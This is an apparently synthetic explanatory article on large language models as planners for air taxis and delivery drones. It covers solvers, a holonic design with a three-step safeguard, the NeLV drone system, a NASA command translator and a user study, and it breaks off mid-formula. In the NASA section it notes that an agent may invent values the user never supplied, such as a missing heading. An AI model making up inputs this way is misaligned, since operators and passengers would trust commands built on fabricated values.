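# Large language models as planners for autonomous air transport: plain-language requests, replanning and oversight

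## Who plans and replans flights today, and where would a language model come in?

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, code or commands in reply to a written prompt. In the last few years, researchers have proposed using LLMs to plan autonomous air transport. A traveller or an operator would describe a trip in ordinary words, and the model would plan a flight or a chain of flights and car rides. If a storm or a closed landing site disrupted the plan, the model would make a new one. The aircraft in these proposals are mostly delivery drones and air taxis. An air taxi, or eVTOL, is a small, usually electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically and carries a few passengers on short trips. It flies between vertiports, the sites where air taxis land, charge and exchange passengers. Engineers and regulators use the term urban air mobility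 for passenger and cargo flights by small, highly automated aircraft in and around cities.

Planning and replanning flights are old jobs that people do every day with the help of conventional software. Almost all the evidence on using language models for these jobs comes from design papers and simulation.

### Who decides what

A dispatcher in the airline's operations centre plans each flight and looks after many flights at once. The dispatcher picks the route and altitude, works out the fuel, names an alternate airport in case the destination closes, and follows the flight until it lands. In the United States the dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for the plan, and both must accept it before the flight leaves. Once the flight is in the air, the captain makes the final decisions.

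Traffic managers manage the airspace as a whole. At the command centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, they compare the number of flights heading for an airport or a block of airspace with the number it can take. When too many are coming, they hold some on the ground or reroute them. Controllers then handle the aircraft one by one. Their first duty is separation, which means keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart, typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruise.

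No air traffic controller keeps small delivery drones apart. According to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*, the agency sends real-time constraints to the operators, who manage their flights within them. A constraint might be airspace that the FAA has closed for a firefighting helicopter. Operators can use automated traffic services for deconfliction, which means changing routes, speeds or times to keep aircraft apart. Each operator sends the service the planned paths and times of its flights, and the service flags overlaps before take-off. When a possible collision is only seconds away, the drone acts on its own. Greenawalt (2026), in the company article *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, describes a detect-and-avoid system that lets Amazon's drones monitor the airspace and make safety decisions independently.

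### One storm

Suppose forecasters expect a line of thunderstorms over Dallas at five in the afternoon. An ordinary sequence would begin in the morning, when the dispatcher of a flight from Chicago reads the forecast, adds fuel for forty minutes of holding and names Austin as the alternate. By one o'clock, traffic managers expect Dallas to take perhaps half its usual arrivals, so they assign later departure times to inbound flights and delay the Chicago flight by fifty minutes. The dispatcher must now deal with a crew that may run out of legal working hours and some passengers who will miss their connections. The airline can still cancel the flight, find another crew or wait, and there is time to phone people about these options.

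An hour from Dallas, the flight can still go round the western end of the line of storms, hold, or divert to Austin. The dispatcher and the captain agree on a plan in a few text messages, and a controller clears the new route. Closer in, the captain sees an unforecast storm cell on the weather radar and asks to turn twenty degrees right. The controller checks nearby traffic and answers within seconds. If two aircraft avoiding the same cell get too close to each other, their collision-avoidance systems instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the crews follow those instructions even if a controller's instructions conflict with them.

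Lower down, a drone operator has stopped launching and has to deal with the drones already in the air. Wing, a delivery company owned by Alphabet, flies a small drone that covers 12 miles before it needs to recharge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Walmart delivery drones are set to touch down in Los Angeles* (2026). At 60 mph, the top speed given in the article, that is twelve minutes of flight. The drones cannot stay up until the storm passes, so each must soon come home or land somewhere else. An air taxi with passengers would face much the same problem, because its battery does not allow an hour of circling and a vertiport with two landing pads fills up quickly.

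In the hours before the storm, planners can consider many options and involve many people, and they do much of this work in words, through forecasts, notices, phone calls and remarks about a tired crew. In the last seconds, a simple algorithm applies a fixed rule without any human deliberation. A language model may need several seconds or more to answer, and the answer may be wrong. Language models therefore seem far better suited to the early planning than to the last-second decisions, although researchers have tried them for both.

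### Air taxis and delivery drones at the end of 2026

How soon this matters for passengers depends on services that mostly have not opened yet. Most of the information about them comes from the companies or from press reports that repeat their claims, and the companies have an interest in sounding close to launch.

In the United States, the two developers nearest to service are the Californian companies Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation. In November, Ryan (2026) reported in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* that both had postponed their first passenger flights to 2027. Joby still needs type certification, the FAA's approval of the aircraft's design. The company has completed three of the five stages and, by its own count, had done 83% of its share of the fourth by 30 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat*. The same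 article reports more than 44,000 passengers for the quarter, but they all flew with Blade, a passenger business Joby owns that uses conventional aircraft such as helicopters, and not in the new air taxi.

Archer has an FAA certificate for piloted flights of its Midnight aircraft in Los Angeles. According to Asianet Newsable's *ACHR Stock Tumbles Overnight On Earnings Miss*, Archer plans to start with runway take-offs and landings, move on to vertical ones, and then carry passengers, possibly before the aircraft has its full type certificate.

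Dubai may be the first city to offer commercial air taxi flights. Christou (2026), in *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch*, reported that the city's transport authority plans to begin with two aircraft flying between Dubai Marina and Dubai International Airport. The Emirati regulator has approved the vertiports at both ends, as Browning (2026) reported in *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service*, but flights must wait for Joby's aircraft and for the remaining operating approvals. Maxim's *Uber Air Taxis Are Officially Debuting In Dubai*, which still expected a launch in 2026, describes a single booking in the Uber app that would cover a car to the vertiport, the flight, and a car at the other end. If the flight is delayed by twenty minutes, both car rides must be replanned too.

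These first services will have a pilot. Joby Aviation (2025) told investors on its third-quarter 2025 earnings call that its air taxi would launch with a fully qualified commercial pilot on board, and Maxim also describes certified commercial pilots flying the Dubai service. Joby and Archer are both working on autonomy too. Joby says another of its aircraft has crossed the United States fully autonomously, which it calls a first for a civilian aircraft, and Archer is about to buy Wisk, a developer of self-flying air taxis, from Boeing.

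People in China already fly without a pilot in the EH216-S, a two-seater built by the Chinese company EHang. An EHang executive said there had been over 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in the city of Hefei, according to 闫 (2026) in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*. These flights were not an ordinary commercial service. In its first-quarter results, EHang (2026) called its two licensed operators' flights internal trial operations and said public ticket sales would come later. A reporter for a Chinese business daily, 吴 (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, learned at the Hefei site in mid-July that the public could reserve flights through an app but that the operator had no approval to sell them tickets. EHang's chief executive said in August that regulators had grown more cautious after a serious accident in June, which involved a piloted light aircraft and had no direct connection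 with EHang. At the end of November, the German investor article *EHang Aktie* still described regular paid service as delayed.

An aircraft without a pilot does not necessarily plan its own flight. When EHang (2026) announced its first public flight in Hong Kong, in August, it described take-off, cruise and hovering along pre-programmed routes. On such a flight, people plan the route before take-off and a crew on the ground operates the aircraft. The proposals for language models concern what to do when a fixed route no longer works.

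Autonomous parcel delivery is much further along than autonomous passenger flight. Wing has completed more than a million deliveries and makes thousands a day in six US cities, the Los Angeles Times reported in November. Amazon planned to reach nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of 2026, six times as many as it served in August. These drones fly beyond the sight of anyone on the ground, which the FAA's ordinary drone rules forbid. The delivery firms therefore operate under individual air carrier certificates, as the agency explains in *The Air Up There Podcast*. A general rule for such flights, which would also cover the automated traffic services, was due on 7 December and was still under government review a few days before, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Flights sometimes go wrong, and in the week of the Los Angeles Times article an Amazon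 delivery drone flew into a wire in Michigan.

### What a solver guarantees

Airlines and traffic managers already use software to compute routes and schedules, and much of it rests on solvers. A solver is a conventional algorithm that finds a plan satisfying constraints stated in mathematical form. Take an air taxi with 80% of its battery charge that must land with at least 25% left, so that it can spend 55%. The direct route to the airport takes 12 minutes and 40% of the charge but crosses the storm. A southern route takes 14 minutes and 58%, and a northern one 16 minutes and 52%. If $t_r$ is the flying time of route $r$ and $b_r$ the charge it uses, the problem is

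$$\min_r \; t_r \quad \text{subject to} \quad b_r \le 80 - 25 \;\text{ and }\; r \text{ stays out of the storm.}$$

The answer is the northern route. It is the slowest of the three and the only one that meets both constraints.

When two hundred aircraft compete for pads, chargers and time slots, there are far too many combinations to list, but solvers can discard most of them without checking each one. Integer programming writes each yes-or-no choice ("aircraft 12 uses pad 3 at 16:10") as a variable that is either 0 or 1, and uses bounds on the best achievable cost to rule out whole families of combinations at once. A* search builds a route step by step, always extending the partial route with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete route it selects has the lowest possible cost.

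A solver of this kind returns a plan that satisfies every constraint, and if it runs to the end, it guarantees that no cheaper plan exists. When no plan fits the constraints, it can prove that, which helps a dispatcher who has to decide what to give up. Running to the end may take longer than the disruption allows, and then the operator has to use the best plan found so far.

A solver's guarantee that a route is optimal applies only to the problem as someone entered it. If nobody has recorded that the airport vertiport closed ten minutes ago, the solver can still return a route there and prove it optimal. Similarly, a "valid plan" is one that passes a stated list of checks, so it may still be unsafe if the list is incomplete.

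### What a language model adds, and what it lacks

Somebody therefore has to describe the situation in terms the solver can use, and a language model looks attractive for this task. A traveller might write, "My mother is coming with me, she walks slowly and feels sick in bumpy air. We need to be at the airport by four, but I don't want to sit around there." A booking form has a box for the arrival time but probably none for the rest. A language model can turn the whole message into constraints, such as arrival between 15:30 and 16:00, ten extra minutes at each change of vehicle, and a preference for smoother air.

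The model supplied the ten-minute figure from patterns in its training text; the traveller never mentioned it. The figure may well be a sensible guess, but in the list of constraints it looks as firm as the battery reserve.

Unforeseen events raise a similar difficulty for conventional software. A vertiport manager might report that a crane is working beside pad 2 until six and that the gusts around it are odd. The software has no data field for odd gusts near a crane, but a language model can connect the message with the flights due at pad 2 and propose sending them elsewhere.

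A language model composes its answer piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the text before it, and nothing in that process guarantees that the battery figures add up. The same request can produce different plans on different runs. Asking the model whether its plan is safe may help catch slips, but it generates that answer the same way, so the answer doesn't prove the plan is safe.

The first of two common remedies is tool calling. The designer gives the model a list of programs, such as a weather service or a route solver, and describes the inputs each one needs. When the model's output contains a correctly formed request for one of them, ordinary software runs the program and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues. In the air taxi example, the model would send the battery limit and the storm's position to a solver and get the northern route back. The solver's guarantee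 then holds for the route, given those inputs, but doesn't cover the model's choice of tool, the numbers it filled in, or what it later tells the passenger.

The other remedy is retrieval, which means looking up stored documents or past plans and adding them to the model's prompt. A model trained last year has no record of this morning's airspace closure, but retrieval can add the closure notice to the prompt. It can also add an outdated notice from last month, or a plan that worked well on a day without wind but may not suit today's conditions.

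How much these weaknesses matter depends on the model's role. If the model translates a request into a problem for a solver, it can misstate the problem, but the solver's route will at least satisfy the constraints as stated. If the model writes the route itself, any assurance has to come from checks made on the route afterwards.

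## How would a language model run an air-taxi trip and handle its disruptions?

*Urban Air Mobility as a System of Systems* (Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models plan an air-taxi trip from the first request to the last leg and revise the plan along the way. The paper presents them as an alternative to classical planners, which need an explicit model of the problem or hand-written rules, and it names no solver in the design. It illustrates the design with one conceptual trip and reports no measurements.

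### Holons and their layers

An air-taxi service in a city would depend on a fleet of aircraft, scooters or cars on the ground, vertiports and air traffic control. Different organisations run these systems with different software, and engineers call the combination a system of systems. One central program could in principle plan for all of them, but the whole service would stop if it failed, and its computing load would grow with the fleets. If every vehicle planned for itself, no single failure would stop the service, but the separate plans together might make a poor plan overall.

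Sadik and colleagues choose an arrangement in between, built from holons. A holon controls itself but is also part of a larger system. An air taxi can be a holon within its fleet, and the fleet a holon within the city's transport network. The writer Arthur Koestler introduced the idea, and the word joins the Greek for "whole" to an ending that stands for "part". Engineers have already used holons in manufacturing to spread control over many machines.

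The language models are a newer addition. *LLM-Enhanced Holonic Architecture for Self-Adaptive System of Systems* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner from January 2025, points out that earlier holonic systems relied on engineers to describe each vehicle or service by hand in a formal vocabulary. Instructing such a system also took technical expertise. A language model might ease both problems, since it can process unfamiliar descriptions and requests in ordinary language.

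Each holon has three layers. The reasoning layer contains the language model. Software tidies the incoming message and adds context the holon needs to the prompt, such as the weather, the traffic and the holon's role in the system. The model then writes a plan in a fixed format that other programs can read. The communication layer turns the plan into commands, tracks free resources and passes messages to other holons. It uses the Robot Operating System, a common software framework for exchanging data between the parts of a robot. The capabilities layer contains the services the holon can perform. A scooter fleet's services might include unlocking a scooter, and a vertiport's might include reserving a pad.

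There are four kinds of holon. Supervisor holons coordinate whole fleets and their schedules. Planner holons turn a supervisor's goal into a sequence of legs, and task holons carry out the legs and monitor conditions on the way. Resource holons represent vehicles, chargers and people, and each passenger or operator uses theirs as an interface to the system. Every holon contains a language model, even one that represents a single vehicle. The design doesn't include a pilot, so it doesn't cover the first piloted services, where the captain would also have to agree to a change of route.

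### The trip from X to Y

The example begins with a passenger who asks for a ride from point X to point Y. The request reaches the top-level supervisor holon, which exchanges messages with one supervisor for the scooters and another for the air taxis. The result is a trip with three legs, which the planner holon writes as

$$P_a = \{T_{a1},\, T_{a2},\, T_{a3}\}.$$

Here $T_{a1}$ is an electric scooter ride to the nearest vertiport, $T_{a2}$ is a flight to the city centre, and $T_{a3}$ is a second scooter ride to the destination. The language model then splits each leg into smaller steps, such as a list of waypoints along the streets for the first ride.

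The earlier paper describes much the same trip, with cars in place of scooters, and shows in more detail how the trip is split. The first leg has its own plan, $P_{a1}$, with steps such as driving 50 metres along a certain street. Ashfaq and colleagues argue that two levels of planning help the system adapt quickly, because a task holon can change the street directions without changing the overall plan.

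Then something blocks the scooter's route to the vertiport. Status monitoring detects the problem, the language model helps to make a new plan, and the trip continues. Sadik and colleagues don't give details of the new plan.

Suppose the passenger was due at the vertiport ten minutes before departure. If the detour adds four minutes, the task holon only has to replace the street directions. If it adds fifteen, the passenger misses the flight, and the planner holon must find another air taxi with enough charge, a free pad at the other end, and a scooter for the later arrival. Holding the original flight instead would delay everyone else on board and occupy a pad that another aircraft may need. Because this affects the whole fleet, a supervisor holon would have to make that decision.

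The researchers give disruptions in the air only a sentence or two each. They suggest replacing a flight with a ground taxi, which is sensible but only possible before take-off. They also imagine that a vertiport closes and a "Scooter Holon can redirect to alternate landing sites" (presumably they mean an air-taxi holon) while the passenger's guaranteed arrival time still holds. But if the nearest open vertiport is ten minutes farther from the destination, there may be no plan that gets the passenger there on time, however good the planner is.

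### "I'm running late" and "Avoid turbulence"

Passengers and operators could also send plain-language messages during a trip. Sadik and colleagues give the example "I'm running late", which the language model would use to adjust schedules or priorities. The right change depends on how late the passenger is, and for what. A passenger who is still at home probably wants a later flight. One who is already on the scooter and has a meeting at six may want a faster trip, but moving them up the air-taxi queue moves someone else back. If the message leaves out these details, the model has to guess or ask. In the forerunner, the researchers left such clarifying questions to future work.

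Their other example is "Avoid turbulence", which the model would turn into a constraint that complies with safety requirements. They write that their description of the trip demonstrates this, but the request doesn't appear there. A usable constraint would need a numerical limit that the request doesn't give, perhaps a maximum gust speed along the route, and a forecast detailed enough to apply it. The request also leaves unclear whether smooth air is a strict requirement or a preference. If it is a requirement, there may be no flight that satisfies it on a windy day. If it is a preference, the planner can accept four extra minutes for a smoother route, but it must not use up the battery reserve to get one.

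### The three-step safeguard

For safety-critical decisions, such as clearance to use a piece of airspace, the supervisor holon follows three steps:

1. It checks the language model's plan against aviation regulations, such as the FAA's rules.
2. It uses live sensor data, for example from collision-avoidance systems, to confirm that the plan is physically feasible.
3. Human operators review high-risk actions on a dashboard. If their approval comes too late, an automatic fallback plan takes effect.

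The value of the check against regulations depends on what performs it. A conventional program can compare a route with a list of closed airspace and will give the same answer every time. Elsewhere, however, Sadik and colleagues have the language model validate airspace compliance. If one model both writes the plan and checks it, it can misread a rule the same way both times and miss the error. Some rules are also hard to put into a program. For instance, US regulations forbid careless or reckless operation of an aircraft, which can't be defined by a list of coordinates.

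Sensor data has a different weakness, because it describes the present and a plan covers the next ten or twenty minutes. A collision-avoidance system can detect a nearby aircraft, but it can't confirm that a pad will be free at 16:10 or that the battery will last against a strengthening headwind. Those checks need forecasts of pad use, wind and energy consumption, and the researchers don't say which program would make these forecasts.

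Human review helps only if dangerous plans reach the operator, and the design doesn't specify how the supervisor holon recognises a high-risk action. If a language model makes that judgement too, it may classify a bad diversion as routine, and no person will review it.

The rule for late approval is probably the best part of the safeguard. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, describe a level at which a person has a limited time to veto an action. If the operator were busy with another aircraft, the computer's action would go ahead by default. Under the rule Sadik and colleagues propose, the air taxi would follow a fallback plan instead of the unreviewed one. This is safer as long as the fallback plan still works. A storm that closes the destination may well close the alternate landing site too, so someone has to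 keep the fallback up to date during the flight.

### Human approval and "without requiring manual intervention"

Sadik and colleagues say that operators can review, approve or override critical decisions, so that safety-sensitive actions stay under human oversight. They also say that when a disruption occurs, the system replans and keeps the service going "without requiring manual intervention".

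These promises don't conflict if they are read narrowly. The second follows the example of the blocked scooter route, and nobody needs an operator's permission to turn left instead of right. But in their discussion, the researchers extend the same independence to air transport, where each holon produces airspace-compliant routes, arranges landing slots with vertiports and replans for battery constraints by itself, without central bottlenecks. They had used airspace clearance as their example of a decision that needs the full safeguard. A dashboard where operators approve plans is also a bottleneck, and a storm would send it many requests at about the same time.

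Both promises could hold if someone sorted the decisions in advance. The researchers do not do this, but a reasonable division might be as follows.

| Decision during the trip | Who or what decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New street directions for a scooter | Software | The rider can see the road and stop |
| A ground taxi instead of the flight, before take-off | Software | The passenger stays on the ground |
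| A later departure on the same approved route | Software, after new checks of weather, charge and pads | The route is familiar, but conditions may have changed |
| Diversion to an alternate that an operator approved before take-off | Software, which also alerts the operator | A person has already judged the plan |
| A new air route or landing site that nobody has approved | Human operator, with a fallback plan if the answer is late | A mistake could endanger people in the air and on the ground |
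| Avoiding a collision that is seconds away | Dedicated collision-avoidance system | There is no time for a person or a language model |

Approving alternates before take-off makes the two promises compatible for flights, because a person has already approved the diversion and nobody has to intervene when it becomes necessary. Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2022), prepared with Wisk, takes a similar approach to pilotless air taxis. In normal operation the aircraft follows defined flight procedures. In an emergency it selects from a finite set of actions that engineers defined beforehand, and it can choose the best emergency landing zone for the energy it has left. Supervisors on the ground each monitor several aircraft. Boeing reserves the word "autonomous" for behaviour in which an operator cannot intervene, and applies it to keeping the aircraft stable.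 This too is only a plan, but it separates human decisions from machine decisions much more clearly.

Sadik and colleagues want a language model because it can adapt plans to novel situations, but a model limited to a finite list of approved diversions loses some of that ability. A solver could probably choose from the list just as well, and with firmer guarantees. If the model writes a new plan instead, either an operator reviews it, which is manual intervention, or the aircraft flies it without human approval. So the promises of human approval and no manual intervention can't both hold for a newly written air route, which is the case in which a language model would add the most.

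Official plans for air taxis reduce the human role as the technology matures. *Breaking Down FAA's Blueprint To Get Air Taxis off the Ground*, in the magazine Flying, reports that the FAA foresees "human-over-the-loop" operations, in which the aircraft would fly autonomously while a person passively watched for alerts. NASA uses the same term for most of the automation in its vision of medium-density air-taxi traffic. A person in this role would not approve each new plan and, according to an FAA design standard, people cannot stay aware of a system's state passively.

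### Untested claims and admitted limits

Sadik and colleagues conclude that their design allows higher throughput, tolerates faults better and improves safety. They also write that it scales better than traditional coordination methods, but they leave the benchmark against conventional methods to future work, along with large simulations, real-world trials and work with regulators. Their claims about resilience and safety are therefore untested.

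One of them looks doubtful even on paper. The researchers argue that spreading control over many holons avoids single points of failure, such as a control tower outage. But in their example the request goes through the top-level supervisor holon, and they describe no backup for it. And if all the holons ran on the same language model, an outage or systematic error in that model would affect the scooters and the air taxis together.

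Sadik and colleagues concede that language models use computing resources and cause delays, which operators would have to manage in real time. The layered structure may make the delays worse. A new plan that passes through the top-level supervisor, both fleet supervisors, a planner and a task holon could need five answers from language models. If each took three seconds and had to wait for the previous one, fifteen seconds would pass before anyone checked the result. The researchers also mention regulation, hardware constraints, data privacy and secure communication as possible obstacles.

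In the earlier paper, Ashfaq and colleagues had already proposed using simulations to measure how performance holds up as vehicles and users are added, how the system responds to road closures and bad weather, how long vehicles stand idle, how fast the system answers, and how satisfied simulated users are. They would compare the results with those of holonic systems that have no language model, which is the right way to find out what the model contributes. However, none of the measures counts unsafe plans, so a system could score well on all of them and still occasionally send an air taxi to a closed vertiport.

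### A later system for homes, greenhouses and factories

*SafeOrchestrate* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, November 2026) describes the nearest thing to an implementation since Sadik and colleagues released the air-taxi design in May 2025. Its system controls household, greenhouse and factory devices, rather than aircraft, from plain-language instructions. The four researchers behind the air-taxi design and two others built the system and tested it in simulation.

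A language model turns an instruction into a logical rule and matches the rule's terms to real sensors and commands. Conventional software then reads the sensors and checks whether the condition for acting is met. For a rule with a single action, the software also runs an SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together. In one example, the instruction is to move a conveyor belt forward if the robot arm is holding an item. If a second rule forbids movement near an obstacle and the sensor detects one, the rules conflict and the software blocks the command.

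The researchers compared this system with one in which the language model sent commands directly to the devices. They used eight tasks and ran each part of a task ten times. With the checks, the system carried out all the required actions in every task. Without them, the language model did about as well on simple tasks but carried out only 17% of the required actions in one that involved changing a speaker's volume when the doorbell rang, notifying the resident and restoring the volume. The unchecked system may have missed some actions because the researchers limited it to three rounds of commands. They also didn't test the parts of their system separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the checks and how much from the more careful translation into rules.

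The result gives some support to placing conventional software between the language model and an air taxi, as the check against regulations would require. It provides little evidence about safety, because the list of safety constraints was empty in all the tests. The researchers did not measure response times. Their software reads the sensors once for each goal, so the data can become outdated during a series of actions. It also drops the time-related parts of a rule, so a requirement to land within ten minutes could lose its deadline.

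When no action passes the checks, the system does nothing. In a greenhouse that is usually harmless for a while, but an air taxi without a new plan keeps flying towards the closed vertiport. The air taxi would need a fallback plan, which this system does not have. A correctly formed rule that misstates what the person meant can also pass every check. Ashfaq and colleagues acknowledge this risk and write that mission-critical uses would still need human review, better domain models or validation for the specific deployment.

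## How is a plain-language request turned into constraints or commands?

One way to put conventional software between a language model and an aircraft is to have the model only interpret the request. The model turns the words into something a program can read, such as a list of stops or a deadline, and a solver makes the plan. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone (UAV) system of this kind, called NeLV. It plans flights for a fixed-wing cargo drone that weighs up to 510 kg at take-off and needs a runway. The paper demonstrates the system on three missions but reports no error rates.

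### The five components of NeLV

The pilot types a request into a chat window, and five components turn it into a flight:

1. The parser, a small language model, extracts the start, the destination, the kinds of places to visit and any limits. Ordinary software then looks up matching places in a map service.
2. The route planner chooses particular places and puts them in order.
3. The path planner adds waypoints between the stops, using weather forecasts, airspace boundaries and population data.
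4. The control platform adds the take-off and landing circuits, and any circling over a stop.
5. The drone's autopilot flies the waypoints while a safety pilot monitors the flight and can intervene.

The pilot has to accept the text plan, the route and the path in turn before the software continues.

For the route planner, each place is a point $v_i$ in a network, and a route $\xi$ is a sequence of such points. The planner looks for the route that solves

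$$\min_{\xi} \sum_{i} \Big( \alpha\, L(v_i, v_{i+1}) - (1-\alpha)\, R(v_{i+1}) \Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\xi) \le C^{\max} \;\text{ and }\; M(\xi) = 1.$$

$L$ is the cost of flying from one place to the next, $R$ is the value of visiting a place, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. $C$ stands for quantities with an upper limit, such as fuel or time, and $M$ equals 1 if the route completes the mission. The algorithm lists the possible orders in which to visit the kinds of stops and discards any order that breaks a limit. For each remaining order, it builds a smaller network from the matching places and finds the best route through it. Either the pilot then chooses among these routes, or the algorithm uses the formula to choose.

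One demonstration is a delivery flight from Indianapolis to Purdue University's airport by way of a pharmacy and a supermarket, which can be visited in either order. The researchers' data include 54 pharmacies and 234 supermarkets in Indianapolis, so a search algorithm has 12,636 possible pairs to consider for each order, which it can do easily.

If no route meets the limits, the algorithm returns the direct route from start to destination. On the delivery flight, the drone would skip both stops. The pilot would probably notice this on the map, but a message that the request is impossible would be much clearer.

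The path planner gives weaker guarantees than the solvers described earlier. It uses particle swarm optimisation, which starts with random paths and repeatedly shifts them towards the best ones found so far, so it may miss the best path. It also heavily penalises paths that enter restricted airspace but does not rule them out. For the delivery flight, the researchers set the weights to favour a short path over avoiding bad weather and restricted airspace. An operator would need to check the planner's path separately before flying it.

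### Checking the forests near Purdue University

In another demonstration, the pilot writes, "I would like to check all forests near Purdue University within 5 km." The table shows how this sentence becomes a problem that software can solve.

| Part of the problem | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | Purdue University | The request |
| Target | Forests | The request |
| Radius | 5,000 metres | The request, after conversion |
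| Number of drones | One, later five | A default, then the pilot's correction |
| Centre of the map search | Purdue University's airport | The researchers' set-up |
| Positions of the forests | Coordinates | OpenStreetMap, a public map service |
| Each drone's stops and their order | Five routes | OR-Tools, Google's optimisation software |

The pilot didn't mention the number of drones, so the system assumed one. When the pilot added that there were five, the model updated the plan. OR-Tools then divided the forests into five sectors and computed a route for each drone. The request contained only one kind of stop, so there was no need to compare orders of different kinds, such as pharmacies and supermarkets. The path planner added nothing to the routes, since the researchers treated weather and airspace risks as negligible over such short distances.

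The model therefore contributed only three items, all taken from one sentence. The pilot asked about forests near the university, but the search circle is centred on the airport. This difference matters little for a patrol but could matter when someone requests a landing site "near the hospital".

The parser also extracts only the kinds of information the designers listed in its prompt. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a pilot who mentions an urgent medicine delivery. Urgency isn't on the list, so it doesn't affect the route.

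*LLMAP* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar parser for errands on the ground, using various language models and 1,000 requests with known correct answers. GPT-4o extracted the time limit correctly in 98% of cases and scored above 99% on the places and on which visit had to come first. It did less well on preferences, with 89% similarity to the correct weights. The smallest models could do far worse. Phi-3-mini got only 37% of the time limits right, though prompting it to reason step by step raised this to 90%. GPT-4o also wrote the requests, so they may be tidier than what real travellers type.

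### From parser to autopilot

Yuan and colleagues place NeLV at the first of five levels of automation. At each higher level, the language model takes over the work of another component.

| Level | What the language model produces | Who or what does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parser | Start, destination and places to visit | Route planner, path planner, control platform and safety pilot |
| 2. Route planner | The sequence of stops | Path planner, control platform and safety pilot |
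| 3. Path planner | All waypoints, including altitudes | Control platform and safety pilot |
| 4. Executor | The full trajectory with take-off and landing, and remote control of the drone | Safety pilot |
| 5. Autopilot | The drone's actions, with explanations | Nobody by default, but the model should ask a supervising pilot for help in difficult situations |

At level 2 the model already replaces the algorithm that searches for the best route, so the main concern becomes whether the routes it writes are valid. The researchers stop at level 1 because they think current general-purpose models aren't capable enough for the higher levels. They name prerequisites for each level, such as airspace information or a flight simulator, but they don't propose a test that a model would have to pass before moving up, which an operator or regulator would surely want.

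Only level 5 has no safety pilot, but the pilot's job changes well before that. At level 1, the pilot can compare the route with three extracted items. At level 4, a single model produces everything from the choice of stops to the landing circuit, so the pilot has no independent intermediate results to compare.

### NASA's command translator

A request can also become a command directly, without a solver. Xue, Verma and colleagues, in *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, built a translator at NASA's Ames Research Center for BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. (They also trained a separate model to avoid collisions.) A user might ask to add a Boeing 777 named AC01 at 50 degrees north and 66 degrees west, heading 97 degrees, at 30,000 feet and 500 knots. The translator should produce

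`CRE AC01 B777 50.0 -66 97 30000 500`

The translator retrieves information from the simulator's documentation, which software splits into short passages that each describe a command. One language-model agent (a model with its own prompt and task) selects the command. A verifier checks that the command exists and that the user has supplied every required value, and the system can ask the user for anything missing. Another agent fills in the values and checks their format. If the simulator returns an error, the system tries again.

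The best model translated 43% of the requests correctly with one agent and 71% with several agents. Two other models reached only 44% and 50% with several agents. All the models were small, with three to eight billion parameters, so larger ones might well do better.

The 71% is hard to interpret. The researchers wrote the test requests themselves, based on the simulator's command language, but don't give the number of requests or the scoring rule. An answer might have to match the expected command exactly, or it might only have to run. They also don't break down the remaining 29%, which could include harmless formatting slips as well as commands to the wrong aircraft.

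To speed up the test, the researchers connected the agent that selects the command directly to the one that fills in the values. This apparently removed the verifier between them, so the 71% is weak evidence of how well verification works. The change may also have encouraged the last agent to invent values, because its prompt calls for a complete command with all required values filled in. If the user forgot the heading, the easiest way to comply is to make one up.

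### Mouse, menus or plain language

In a Georgia Tech study, *A Natural Language Interface for Multi-Constraint Spatiotemporal Planning via LLM-Parameterized Mixed-Integer Scheduling*, Ye, Luebbers and Gombolay tested whether people benefit from describing a plan in words. They asked 30 people to route a simulated ship around the Gulf of Mexico in three ways. In manual control, people clicked on the map and the ship sailed straight towards that point. In the template version, they chose constraints from menus. In the language version, they typed a request, and GPT-4 wrote Python code that set up the problem. The template and language versions used the same planning software, which set the order of visits with an integer-programming scheduler and found the path with A*.

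Participants watched an unlabelled video of a voyage and tried to reproduce its plan, so they had no written instruction to copy. There were five kinds of task:

- visiting certain places in any order
- visiting places in a fixed order
- going to the nearest place
- going to the farthest place under a condition such as staying near the coast
- visiting every place on one side of the start

Each participant did every kind of task with each interface and had up to five attempts per map.

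| Average result | Manual control | Templates | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time (presumably in seconds) | 327 | 639 | 465 |
| Travel time relative to the target route | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Attempts before accepting a plan | 2.67 | 3.13 | 1.90 |
| Usability score (higher is better) | 73.5 | 69.4 | 84.0 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 30.1 | 26.4 | 15.8 |

The language interface was faster than the menus, and people found it easier. The routes were equally good because the same solver computed them. Manual planning was fastest, but the ships took much longer to arrive, partly because people stopped them to think or ran them into the coast.

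The comparison somewhat favours the language interface, because the menus had no direct way to express the last two kinds of task. Ye and colleagues deliberately included these tasks to represent new missions that nobody had programmed into the menus. The route figures also exclude the 24 scenarios, out of 450, that ended with a plan that didn't match the video. These were spread almost evenly over the three interfaces. Whether the benefits carry over to aircraft is uncertain, since a ship can wait while its operator rephrases a request.

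### A correct plan for the wrong problem

The language model in the Georgia Tech study misstated the problem in about 5% of attempts. One of the most common errors was to read "Go to Fish A, B, C" as an instruction to visit any one of the three fishing sites. In the scheduler, a requirement to visit at least $k$ places from a set $S$ has the form

$$\sum_{i \in S} v_i \ge k,$$

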